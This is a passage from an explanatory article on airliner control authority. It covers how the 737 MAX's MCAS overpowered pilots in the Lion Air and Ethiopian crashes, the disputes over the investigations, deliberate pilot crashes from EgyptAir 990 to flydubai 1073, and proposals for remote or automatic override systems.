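MCAS was meant to operate when a pilot was pulling into a high angle of attack. The safeguard switches, which stopped runaway trim when a pilot pulled back on the column, would have turned it off just when Boeing wanted it, so Boeing made MCAS bypass them. As a result, pulling back could not stop a runaway caused by MCAS.

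Pilots had two other ways to intervene. Thumb switches on the control wheel trim the stabilizer electrically, and pressing them interrupted MCAS. But five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS could start again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. To stop it permanently, the crew had to use a pair of cutout switches between the pilots, which disconnect the trim motor, and then trim by turning a large wheel by hand. In its preliminary review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its resetting as the second.

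### How repeated activations outran the elevator

The stabilizer is much larger than the elevator it carries, so moving it one degree affects the plane's pitch more than moving the elevator one degree. Suppose, for illustration, that it has twice the effect, and that the pilot can hold no more than 8 degrees of elevator against the forces on the column. The elevator can then offset at most 4 degrees of stabilizer movement.

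If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot trims back r degrees in between, the elevator needed after n activations is

E = 2 × [2.5n − r(n − 1)]

| Trimmed back each time | Elevator needed after first activation | After second | Activation that exceeds 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost nothing | 5° | 10° | second |
| 1° | 5° | 8° | third |
| 2° | 5° | 6° | fifth |
| 2.5° | 5° | 5° | never |

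A pilot could keep countering MCAS indefinitely only by completely undoing every activation. This was hard because MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, while the thumb switches moved it at only about 0.2 with the flaps up. A full activation took a little over 9 seconds, and undoing it took 12.5. If the aircraft accelerated in the meantime, the control column also took more force to move.

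The real limits varied with speed and loading, but the pattern matches a simulator test by Indonesia's investigators. They found that the column became "too heavy" to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

Boeing had considered repeated MCAS activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. That is true only in the last row of the table. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabilizer would be far from its correct position. The engineer did not think this was a safety issue. Two days later, attendees at a meeting agreed that no redesign was needed for false sensor readings.

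### The Lion Air crew who stopped it

As far as investigators know, MCAS first activated on false data in airline service on 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air 737 MAX. Mechanics at Denpasar in Bali had just replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and it read about 21 degrees too high.

As the aircraft took off for Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings no longer agreed with the first officer's. He compared the displays with the standby instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. After the flaps came up, the stabilizer repeatedly trimmed nose-down, and the first officer said the column was getting heavy. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor. He later turned it back on, but the problem returned and he switched it off again.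 The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand, with the stick shaker still going.

The pilots had never heard of MCAS. They treated the symptom as runaway trim and followed the procedure for it, as Boeing had expected. But they had advantages that other crews could not count on, including a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. They also acted only after the trimming had recurred several times, not within a few seconds.

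The pilots' report afterwards was incomplete. The maintenance log recorded speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation, says the fault therefore went uncorrected.

### Lion Air 610

A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again at take-off, and the captain's instruments again showed the wrong speed and altitude. The pilots asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed, and the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist.

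MCAS activated when the pilots retracted the flaps. It stopped when they extended the flaps again, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that the two events were connected. When they retracted the flaps a second time, it resumed. Over about six minutes, it activated more than 20 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet and the stabilizer close to its correct position. His situation was close to the one in the last row of the table.

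About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer pressed the trim switch for shorter periods than the captain had, so each MCAS activation left the stabilizer further nose-down. He pulled harder and harder on the column until he could no longer hold the nose up. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off.

The captain had been making small trim corrections while dealing with the radio, the warnings and the checklist. There is no sign that he explained them, and he may not have realised how much depended on them. The pilots also did not know that the previous crew had used the cutout switches.

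Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's (2019) summary in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin on how to respond to false angle-of-attack readings, and the FAA made the procedure compulsory. Twelve days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a message that described MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board, therefore had information that the Lion Air crews had lacked.

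Just after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The stick shaker started on the captain's side. The table gives the recorded stabilizer position in the units pilots use, each roughly one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Local time | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40:00 | First MCAS activation, lasting 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
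| 08:40:12 | Crew trim briefly | 2.4 |
| 08:40:20 | Second activation | 0.4 |
| 08:40:28 | Crew trim for longer | 2.3 |
| 08:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout switches; captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 08:40:41 | Third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 |
| 08:41:46 | First officer tries to trim by hand and soon reports that it is not working | about 2.2 |
| 08:43:11 | Two very short electric trim inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
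| 08:43:20 | Fourth activation, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The aircraft then dived, and the recording ended less than half a minute later.

### Why the cutout switches and trim wheel did not save them

The crew identified the right switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. The switches worked, but they froze the stabilizer about 2.3 units nose-down from its position before the activation, so both pilots had to keep pulling hard just to stay level.

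The crew could now trim only by turning the wheel by hand. The wheel turns a long screw that moves the stabilizer, and the force of the air on the stabilizer puts a load on that screw. The load grows with the square of airspeed. It also grows when the pilot holds the elevator up, because the elevator's force opposes the movement the crew are trying to make. Manuals for early 737s described a technique in which the pilots relaxed their pull for a moment, wound the wheel while the load was lower, then pulled up again. This uses up height because the nose drops when the pilots relax their pull, and the Ethiopian crew had little height to spare.

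The aircraft's high speed made the situation worse. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Aerodynamic load rises with the square of speed, so it is about 85% higher at 340 knots than at 250. The crew could have pulled back the thrust levers, and the American investigators criticised them for not doing so. But a stick shaker had been warning them of an imminent stall since take-off, which was a reason to leave the power on.

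Boeing had also changed the cutout switches. On the previous generation of 737, one switch disconnected the automatic trim and left the pilots' thumb switches working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. The Ethiopian crew could not turn off MCAS without losing the electric trim that would have reversed its effects.

The late trim inputs imply that the crew had turned the trim motor back on, against the published procedure. If so, they had a real chance of regaining control, because holding the thumb switch for about 12 seconds would have restored the missing 2.3 units of trim, and MCAS could not have acted while they held it. Instead, for reasons nobody knows, they pressed it only twice, briefly, and MCAS started again.

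### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the probable cause, which describes repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs as "unrecoverable".

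The NTSB took part in the investigation because Boeing is American. It accepted that MCAS played a role but, in comments quoted by FlightGlobal, said that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time, and that the probable cause should include this. The BEA, which had also assisted, published its own objections in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both agencies said that the Ethiopian investigators had left out information from the flight recorders.

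Investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians blamed electrical faults that began in production, but the NTSB said the evidence didn't support this. The NTSB and the BEA thought a bird had probably struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The Ethiopians replied that they had found no physical trace of a bird near the flight path, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings*. The sensor's reading jumped suddenly to an impossible angle, which fits a broken vane well, and the absence of bird remains is weak evidence against a strike.

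A third dispute was over what the crew had been told. AVweb's *NTSB Announces Detailed Criticism Of Ethiopia’s Max 8 Accident Findings* reports that the NTSB called it "misleading" to claim that Boeing had given crews no proper procedures, because Boeing had issued them four months earlier.

Neither the Ethiopian bureau nor the NTSB was fully detached. The bureau belonged to the transport ministry of the country that owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and approved the aircraft. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB therefore carries some weight. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed" in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, while fully acknowledging Boeing's responsibility. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on the flight,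 was distressed by the accounts that disputed the report.

A crew who had reduced thrust early and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches would probably have survived, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a word for the whole flight. It better describes the crew's position a minute or two later, when the trim motor was off, the speed was high and the trim wheel was too heavy to turn. The NTSB's argument is also weaker than it may seem, because a procedure that works only when a startled crew carry it out in the right order, during a false stall warning close to the ground, is a poor safeguard against the failure of one sensor.

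### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety case depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a trim runaway and respond within about four seconds, a figure in line with FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review highlighted another assumption from that guidance, that a pilot who feels a heavy column will immediately trim to relieve it. The review team looked for studies supporting the guidance on reaction times and found none.

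In November 2012, two Boeing pilots tried a stabilizer runaway during a wind-up turn in a simulator. One recognised it and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that the company shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots. The project's chief engineer said he learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview with the committee. He had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

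The test involved only two pilots in one manoeuvre and did not simulate either crash. But it should have made Boeing doubt that four seconds was a safe assumption, especially as both pilots tested aircraft professionally.

The simulations also left out most of what the accident crews faced, and the NTSB found that Boeing had not examined the other alerts a failed sensor would set off. On the MAX, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Some of these warnings came before MCAS activated, and each pointed to a different checklist, so the problem was less obvious than a runaway trim motor on its own. None of the crews on the three flights responded as Boeing had assumed.

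An FAA office reached a similar view after the first crash. In an unfinished draft, it found that Boeing had complied with the certification rules but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. By then Boeing and the FAA had agreed that MCAS needed new software, but they did not think the risk justified interim measures beyond the compulsory procedure. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

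### What pilots were not told

In 2013, Boeing employees met and raised the concern that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that makes small stabilizer adjustments. That description was technically accurate. Boeing also told the FAA about MCAS by name several times, sometimes calling it new. But it gave the details to separate groups in the agency, and few people there understood the whole system.

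On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the crew manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the change, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

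Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later defended leaving MCAS out of the manual by saying that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly rather than details of each system. The principle is reasonable, and the Denpasar crew managed without knowing about MCAS. But the Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of it might mistake it for speed trim. Pilots are used to seeing the trim wheel move by itself for a few seconds, so the first activation would not look like a failure.

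The pilots also lacked an alert that the MAX was supposed to display when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because the software linked it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 but did not acknowledge it publicly until after the Lion Air crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor the night before the crash.

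### Authority, disclosure or sensing

Each of these explanations has merit. MCAS would not have activated on any of the three flights if it had received correct data, and comparing the two sensors would have revealed the error every time. That comparison would have been the simplest way to prevent both crashes, but it would not have made the design safe in general, because two sensors can fail together, as the frozen vanes did on the Lufthansa flight.

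Telling pilots about MCAS matters less than the public argument suggests, though three flights are too few to settle the point. The first Lion Air crew stopped MCAS without knowing about it. The Ethiopian crew had been sent a description and used the correct switches but still crashed, although reading a bulletin is not the same as practising in a simulator. Knowing about MCAS would probably have helped the second Lion Air crew most, because they had about six minutes and their captain was already countering it.

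MCAS's most serious fault was its excessive authority, which turned false sensor readings into fatal accidents. If it had been limited to a single activation of 0.6 degrees, a false reading would have made the control column somewhat heavier, and the pilots would have had time to sort out the problem. But the limit was 2.5 degrees and MCAS could activate repeatedly, so the same reading could cause it to overpower a pilot pulling with full strength.

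On paper, the pilots always had final authority. No software restricted the elevator, the thumb switches took priority over MCAS, and the cutout switches disconnected it. But this authority was nominal, because pilots could use it only if they knew which system was moving the stabilizer, which control would stop it and in what order to act. An Airbus pilot facing a hard limit at least knows from training that the limit exists.

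MCAS arguably broke with Boeing's philosophy of pilot authority. Boeing's requirements stated that MCAS must not interfere objectionably with the pilot's flying or with recovery from a dive, but it interfered with both. The philosophy also contributed to the problem, because a company that trusts pilots to overrule the automation can easily come to count on them to do so and accept a weaker design as a result. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended instead that designers remove hazards through the design itself and rely on pilot action as little as possible.

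### The redesigned MCAS

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. In its response to the Indonesian report that October, Boeing said the new software would let MCAS act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to override MCAS with the control column, even at its maximum effect. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with simulator training for its pilots, and EASA followed in January 2021.

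When two sensors disagree, the flight computers cannot identify the faulty one, as they could by majority vote with three. This hardly matters for MCAS, because the MAX is flyable without it and the computers can switch it off when the readings differ. Losing flight protection is more serious on an Airbus.

The limit on total movement is the most important of the three changes because it still works if the other two fail. If ice froze both sensors at the same high angle, they would agree and MCAS would activate. The column would become heavier and the pilot would pull harder, but the elevator could still raise the nose. This is the kind of soft limit Boeing had always advocated, and it resembles what the company had built into the tanker years earlier.

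Boeing claimed that the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". That is reasonable for MCAS itself, but a single bad sensor can still cause a false stick shaker warning and conflicting displays.

### The further angle-of-attack and alerting changes

European regulators wanted the MAX to have a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing agreed to develop one. It calculates the angle instead of measuring it with another vane, so ice or a bird cannot damage it directly. The crew would also get a way to silence a false stick shaker warning. Until then, Europe and Canada allowed pilots to stop it by pulling a circuit breaker.

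In December 2022, the US Congress exempted the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, the largest version, from a requirement for a modern alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency to help crews decide what to deal with first. In return, it required the calculated angle of attack and a means of shutting off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must have both on every MAX they fly within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

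The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so that deadline cannot fall before 2029. In late 2026, US law therefore still allows airlines to fly the MAX without either improvement. The new MCAS can no longer overpower a pilot, but a crew whose sensor fails at take-off may still have to work out why the control column is shaking.

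## Pilots who mean to crash: EgyptAir 990, Germanwings 9525 and flydubai 1073

Airbus and Boeing both design their controls for pilots who are trying to save the aircraft, as the 737 MAX crews were. But a few pilots have crashed airliners on purpose, and prosecutors say another tried to in September 2026. A soft limit can only slow such a pilot down, and a hard limit helps only if the pilot would have to exceed it to crash.

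### Opposing inputs on EgyptAir 990

EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 with 217 people on board, left New York for Cairo early on 31 October 1999. About half an hour later, at 33,000 feet, the captain went to the toilet and left a relief first officer alone at the controls.

The recorders show that the autopilot disconnected and that the thrust levers moved to idle about eight seconds later. The elevators then moved nose-down and the aircraft dived. The relief first officer quietly repeated "I rely on God" in Arabic.

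The captain returned within about 15 seconds and asked what was happening. Soon afterwards the two elevators, which normally move together, split, with the left moving nose-up and the right nose-down. At almost the same moment, someone cut off the fuel to both engines. The captain said "pull with me", and within seconds the recorders lost power. According to radar data, the aircraft levelled off at about 16,000 feet, climbed to about 25,000 and then dived into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

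The 767's control columns are linked, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can override the link. Boeing designed them this way so that one pilot could still fly if the other's controls jammed. The captain's column is on the left, so the NTSB read the elevator split as a sign that he was pulling while the relief first officer pushed. In 2002, the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined why he made them.

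Egypt's civil aviation authority disagreed, arguing that he had not dived the aircraft deliberately and that a mechanical fault in the right elevator's controls was a more plausible cause. It cited sheared rivets in the wreckage. The NTSB had tested several such faults and found that none matched the recorded movements and that a pilot could have recovered from any of them.

Both countries had an interest in the answer, since the airline belonged to the Egyptian state and the aircraft was American. The American explanation is still stronger. A faulty elevator would not pull the thrust levers to idle just before the nose dropped, or cut off the fuel. The recordings are much weaker evidence of motive, and the NTSB was right to leave that open.

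The linked columns let the captain feel someone pushing against him, which is the advantage Boeing claims for them, but they did not let him take control. Airbus sidesticks would not have solved this problem either, because each has a button that gives its pilot sole control.

### Germanwings 9525 and a selected altitude of 100 feet

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320, was cruising at 38,000 feet from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain stepped out, leaving the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the reinforced door and reset the autopilot to an altitude of about 30 metres, according to Ynetnews' *From MH370 to Germanwings*, a survey of suspected deliberate crashes. The captain pounded on the door and tried to force it open for roughly ten minutes before the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

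The Germanwings co-pilot selected an altitude of 100 feet, the lowest an A320 pilot can choose. The French investigators found that he had briefly selected it several times on the outward flight that morning, also while the captain was out of the cockpit.

Germanwings 9525 stayed within every limit as it descended. It lost about 33,000 feet in ten minutes, or 3,300 feet per minute. At a true airspeed of around 440 knots, its path sloped down at only about 4 degrees, while Airbus allows the nose to pitch down 15 degrees. The load factor stayed close to 1 g, the wings were far from stalling, and the speed settled just below the 350-knot operating maximum. Crews descend faster than this when an aircraft loses cabin pressure, so a rule against rapid descents would have interfered with an emergency procedure without reliably stopping the co-pilot.

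Envelope protection guards against loss of control, but it does not stop a pilot from deliberately flying into the ground. On Germanwings 9525, the normal control law and the autopilot worked as Airbus had designed them to, and they flew the aircraft into the mountain more precisely than the co-pilot might have done by hand. The ground proximity system sounded a warning in the last half-minute but could not change the flight path. Automatic ground avoidance, which some fighters have, would have opposed the descent itself.

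### The attack on flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, a flydubai 737 MAX 8 was flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with 174 passengers when a fight in the cockpit ended in a steep dive. In the most recent official account, given on 3 October, United Arab Emirates prosecutors said the co-pilot had attacked the captain, Smit Machchhar, with a crash axe, which airlines keep in the cockpit for breaking through doors and panels. They said he had also tried to take control of the aircraft (Khaleej Times, *FZ1073 incident*, 2026).

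On 9 October they also said the co-pilot, who is 29, had planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport and had used two earlier trips to learn the route. UA.News' *UAE President awards flydubai crew the Order of Zayed II* says investigators also reported a confession in which he described the attacks of 11 September 2001 as his inspiration. No court has tested the authorities' claims.

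Machchhar told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that the aircraft began to descend rapidly after the co-pilot struck him several times. He managed to open the cockpit door, and crew members and passengers restrained the attacker. Flydubai said off-duty crew on board secured the aircraft, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026). The aircraft landed safely at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

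Press reports differ on how far the aircraft fell. The Straits Times' *Like a 'vertical roller coaster'* (2026), a Reuters report on an instructor who recreated the dive in a simulator, gives 16,000 feet in about 30 seconds. UA.News gives 17,000 feet in less than a minute. The figure with the clearest origin is from the tracking service Flightradar24, which recorded a drop of more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. That is an average of at least 28,000 feet per minute, more than eight times the rate of the Germanwings descent.

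It is unclear whether anyone commanded the dive. Alon Farag, a former El Al captain, suggested in the Israeli newspaper Globes' explainer *מי יכול לפתוח את דלת הקוקפיט, וכיצד מפעילים את אות החירום?* that a blow to the control column had probably disconnected the autopilot. The alleged target was in Israel, so a dive over the Arabian desert does not fit the plan the prosecutors described. The co-pilot may have changed his mind when the captain fought back, or the struggle itself may have pushed the nose down.

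The aircraft landed with part of its tail missing. Farag identified the part as the rudder and thought it had torn off during the dive. A 737 can land without its rudder if there is little crosswind, because the pilot can still steer with the ailerons and control pitch with the elevators. Hindustan Times' *Flydubai jet fell 14,000 feet in about half-a-minute* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the aircraft was approaching the speed of sound. The Jerusalem Post's *Flydubai plane damage resulted from extreme speeds, angles, G-force loads* quotes Tony Farina, an aerodynamicist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who doubted the aircraft would ever fly again.

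### Whether hard limits would have changed the dive

A rough calculation shows how much difference Airbus's 15-degree nose-down limit would have made to the flydubai dive.

| | flydubai 1073, average | Descent at 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | at least 28,000 ft/min | about 13,100 ft/min |
| Height lost in 30 seconds | more than 14,000 ft | about 6,500 ft |
| Time from 34,000 ft to sea level at that rate | about 73 seconds | about 2 minutes 35 seconds |

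The right-hand column assumes a true airspeed of 500 knots and a path that slopes down at the same angle as the nose. In practice Airbus's speed protection would have slowed the descent further, and the aircraft might have kept its rudder.

A hard limit would therefore have more than doubled the time available to open the door and overpower the attacker. That would have helped, because the people who saved the flight had to get into the cockpit first. But the limit would not have stopped the descent. A pilot who meant to crash could still have held the stick forward and reached the ground within a few minutes.

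A load limit would not have prevented the recovery either. The formula used for China Airlines 006 gives a height loss of about 3,000 feet for an aircraft pulling out of a 35-degree dive at 550 knots and 2.5 g. The flydubai aircraft levelled off with roughly 20,000 feet below it.

The same reasoning applies to EgyptAir 990, where a shallower dive would have given the captain more time to regain control, but not to Germanwings 9525, because the co-pilot never flew the aircraft near a limit.

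### How many deaths pilots have caused deliberately

At least 800 people worldwide have died since 2005 in crashes that American officials suspected or confirmed were caused deliberately by pilots, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal count, as summarised in Romanian by Arvinte (2026) in *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul*. Annual deaths in commercial aviation fell by 35% over two decades in which the number of flights grew by 37%.

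Most of the 800 died in crashes that local investigators have not attributed to a pilot.

| Flight | Deaths | Position of the local investigators in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 370, 2014 | 239 | Could not determine why it left its route; did not rule out a third party |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | 150 | Deliberate act by the co-pilot |
| China Eastern 5735, 2022 | 132 | No final report |
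| Air India 171, 2025 | 260, including people on the ground | No final report |

The three unconfirmed cases account for more than 600 deaths, about three-quarters of the total. According to Jenkins and Butterworth's *Weapons of mass destruction*, the China Eastern 737 dived from 29,000 feet to 8,000, recovered briefly and then hit the ground almost vertically. In May 2022, unnamed Western investigators ruled out a structural cause and suggested that a crew member might have crashed the plane on purpose. A group of Indian pilots disputes the theory that a pilot was responsible for the Air India crash, and India's investigators have promised an objective inquiry.

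American officials may have good grounds for their suspicions, since they often assist in foreign investigations of Boeing aircraft. Ynetnews says investigators and airlines are often reluctant to call a crash deliberate when they cannot prove a motive. Still, a suspicion reported in a newspaper is weaker evidence than a published report, and the true total could be well below 800.

The rise in deaths attributed to pilot suicide is easy to exaggerate. Insurance Journal (2022), using Bloomberg figures, reported that these deaths had increased while accidents became rarer. If investigators confirmed the China Eastern crash as a suicide, deliberate acts would have killed more people than all other causes since the start of 2021. That period was little more than a year, though, and the comparison depended largely on that one crash. As accidents become rarer, deliberate crashes will make up a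 growing share of deaths even if pilots commit them no more often than before.

### Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot

The obvious remedy for a pilot who means to crash is to take control away from the cockpit. In September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush promised to look for technology that would let controllers take over a distressed aircraft and land it remotely. Arvinte reports that Boeing and the equipment maker Honeywell studied ways to override pilots' commands.

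In 2006, Boeing patented an autopilot that nobody in the cockpit could switch off once it was active. *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights*, an opinion article in Mint, describes how the system would detect a security breach, lock the pilots out of the controls and transfer control to a qualified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Boeing says it has never installed the system on its commercial aircraft.

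The main reason is the risk of hacking. Without such a link, an attacker has to get into the cockpit of each aircraft, whereas someone who broke the link's encryption or bribed an operator might control many aircraft from a distance, and their crews could not stop it. A software fault could also activate the system by mistake. Pilots could not then switch it off, as the Lufthansa crew did with their air data units in 2014, because the system is designed to have no off switch.

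Legal responsibility is another obstacle. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, also an opinion article, says no regulator has been willing to decide who would hold the key. An airline, a government or a manufacturer could hold it, but a flight often crosses several countries, some of which may not trust one another.

Deliberate crashes are so rare that a system to override pilots would have to be very safe to do more good than harm. Jenkins and Butterworth cite an industry estimate of 601 million airline flights from the start of 2004 to June 2022. If pilots deliberately crashed four of those flights, the rate was about one in 150 million. Even if an override prevented every deliberate crash, it would have to cause fewer than one comparable disaster in 150 million flights, counting hacking, false activation and failure. That would be hard to show,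 because engineers can estimate how often a component will fail far more easily than how often someone will try to hack the system.

A remote pilot would also need time to notice the problem, decide that it was not an ordinary emergency and take over. On EgyptAir 990, less than a minute passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the end of the recording, and the flydubai dive lasted about 30 seconds. Germanwings is the best case for remote control, because controllers had about ten minutes and called the aircraft repeatedly without an answer.

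### FedEx 705 and the pilot who flew violently

An automatic trigger would be faster than a person on the ground, but FedEx Flight 705 shows how difficult it would be for the system to distinguish an attacker from a pilot fighting an attacker.

On 7 April 1994, an off-duty FedEx flight engineer travelling on the company's DC-10 freighter from Memphis attacked the three crew members with hammers. He was facing a disciplinary hearing, and prosecutors said he planned to crash the aircraft and make it look like an accident so that his family could collect the insurance. While the captain and flight engineer fought him, the first officer, Jim Tucker, whose skull was fractured, climbed steeply, rolled the aircraft almost onto its back and dived to knock the attacker off his feet. The crew eventually overpowered the attacker, the captain landed at Memphis, and all four men survived.

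A computer monitoring only the aircraft's movements could easily have misidentified Tucker as the attacker. A system that locked the controls after an extreme roll or dive would have stopped the pilot who was saving the flight, but it would not have been triggered by the gentle Germanwings descent. Locking the controls might still have prevented the FedEx aircraft from crashing, but it would not have stopped the man with the hammer, and Tucker would have lost his only means of fighting back.

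FedEx 705 also gives some support to Boeing's approach to pilot authority, since an Airbus would have stopped Tucker's roll at 67 degrees. But a pilot can make it very hard for people to stand without exceeding Airbus's limits. The pitch-down that threw people against the ceiling on Qantas 72 stayed within Airbus's load limits. Airbus's limits would have left Tucker a lot of freedom to manoeuvre, though nobody can say whether it would have been enough.

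### Keeping a second person in the cockpit

The crashes of EgyptAir 990 and Germanwings 9525 both began when one pilot left the cockpit. After Germanwings, EASA recommended that at least two people, including one qualified pilot, stay in the cockpit throughout a flight, according to *Stora hotet mot flygsäkerheten*, Dagens PS's Swedish account of the Journal's article. EASA later let airlines assess the risk and decide for themselves. Farag says no general rule now forbids leaving a pilot alone.

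A flight attendant in the spare seat could at least open the door for the returning captain. But a determined attacker can overpower a colleague, and the second person might also be the threat. On flydubai 1073, the captain opened the door. Otherwise, rescuers would have been blocked by the reinforced door that regulators required after 2001 to stop hijackers.

The danger of a pilot crashing deliberately is a serious objection to Airbus's plans for letting one pilot fly alone in the cruise while the other rests. Pilots' groups, American regulators and Boeing have been sceptical, according to Arvinte, and Boeing executives have discussed the danger of a malicious pilot alone at the controls. Mike Whitaker, who ran the FAA under President Biden, called it a huge risk and the reason the concept fails. Airbus says it supports a two-pilot cockpit and wants to use the technology to make flying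 safer.

Pilots are already alone for a few minutes on many flights, and the Germanwings co-pilot needed only about ten minutes. Planned rest periods would leave one pilot alone for hours, at predictable times. The added risk is probably small in absolute terms, because pilots so rarely crash on purpose. Automation that handles an incapacitated pilot would not remove that risk, since a malicious pilot is awake, trained and able to give plausible answers on the radio.

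Better screening and medical care might prevent some attacks before the flight. The French investigators found that a doctor had recommended hospital treatment for the Germanwings co-pilot, but German privacy law kept doctors from alerting the aviation authorities. The European Union has since begun to require doctors to report serious mental health problems in pilots. Pilots who expect to lose their licences could then avoid treatment, so regulators are also trying to make it easier for them to return to work. Medical screening would be less likely to stop an attacker with a political motive. Dagens PS relays the Journal's report that Oman Air had barred the flydubai co-pilot from flying and put him in a deradicalisation programme before flydubai hired him. If that is correct, a background check could have been more useful than any change to the controls.

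### Boeing's plans for its next aircraft

Boeing still plans to leave pilots the final decision on how its next aircraft flies, but expects to add automatic safeguards that could make an accidental or deliberate crash harder, according to Prime's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Journal's article. Arvinte adds that Boeing is designing the aircraft for two pilots. Unnamed sources described the plans but did not say how the safeguards would work. Boeing declined to discuss deliberate crashes with the Journal, but said it supports legislation on pilots' mental health.

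The two aims conflict if the same pilot can start a dive and cancel the safeguard against it. Even so, a safeguard that an attacker had to cancel repeatedly or hold off by force would keep him busy and could give others time to act. On flydubai 1073, a few more seconds might have mattered, because the captain could still open the door. But the Germanwings co-pilot had ten minutes behind a locked door, so he could have cancelled every warning the aircraft produced.

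## Automatic takeover that the pilot can cancel: fighter jets and emergency landing

Boeing reportedly wants its next aircraft to have automatic safeguards while pilots keep the final decision. American fighters have flown with both since 2014. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not intervene, even in a steep dive or very low flight, unless the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. It then briefly takes over, flies the aircraft clear and returns control. The pilot can interrupt it at any point.

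Auto GCAS leaves the pilot's commands alone until almost the last moment, then replaces them completely, whereas the hard and soft limits on airliners restrict or resist those commands. It also protects against hitting the ground, which envelope protection does not.

### How the system decides to pull up

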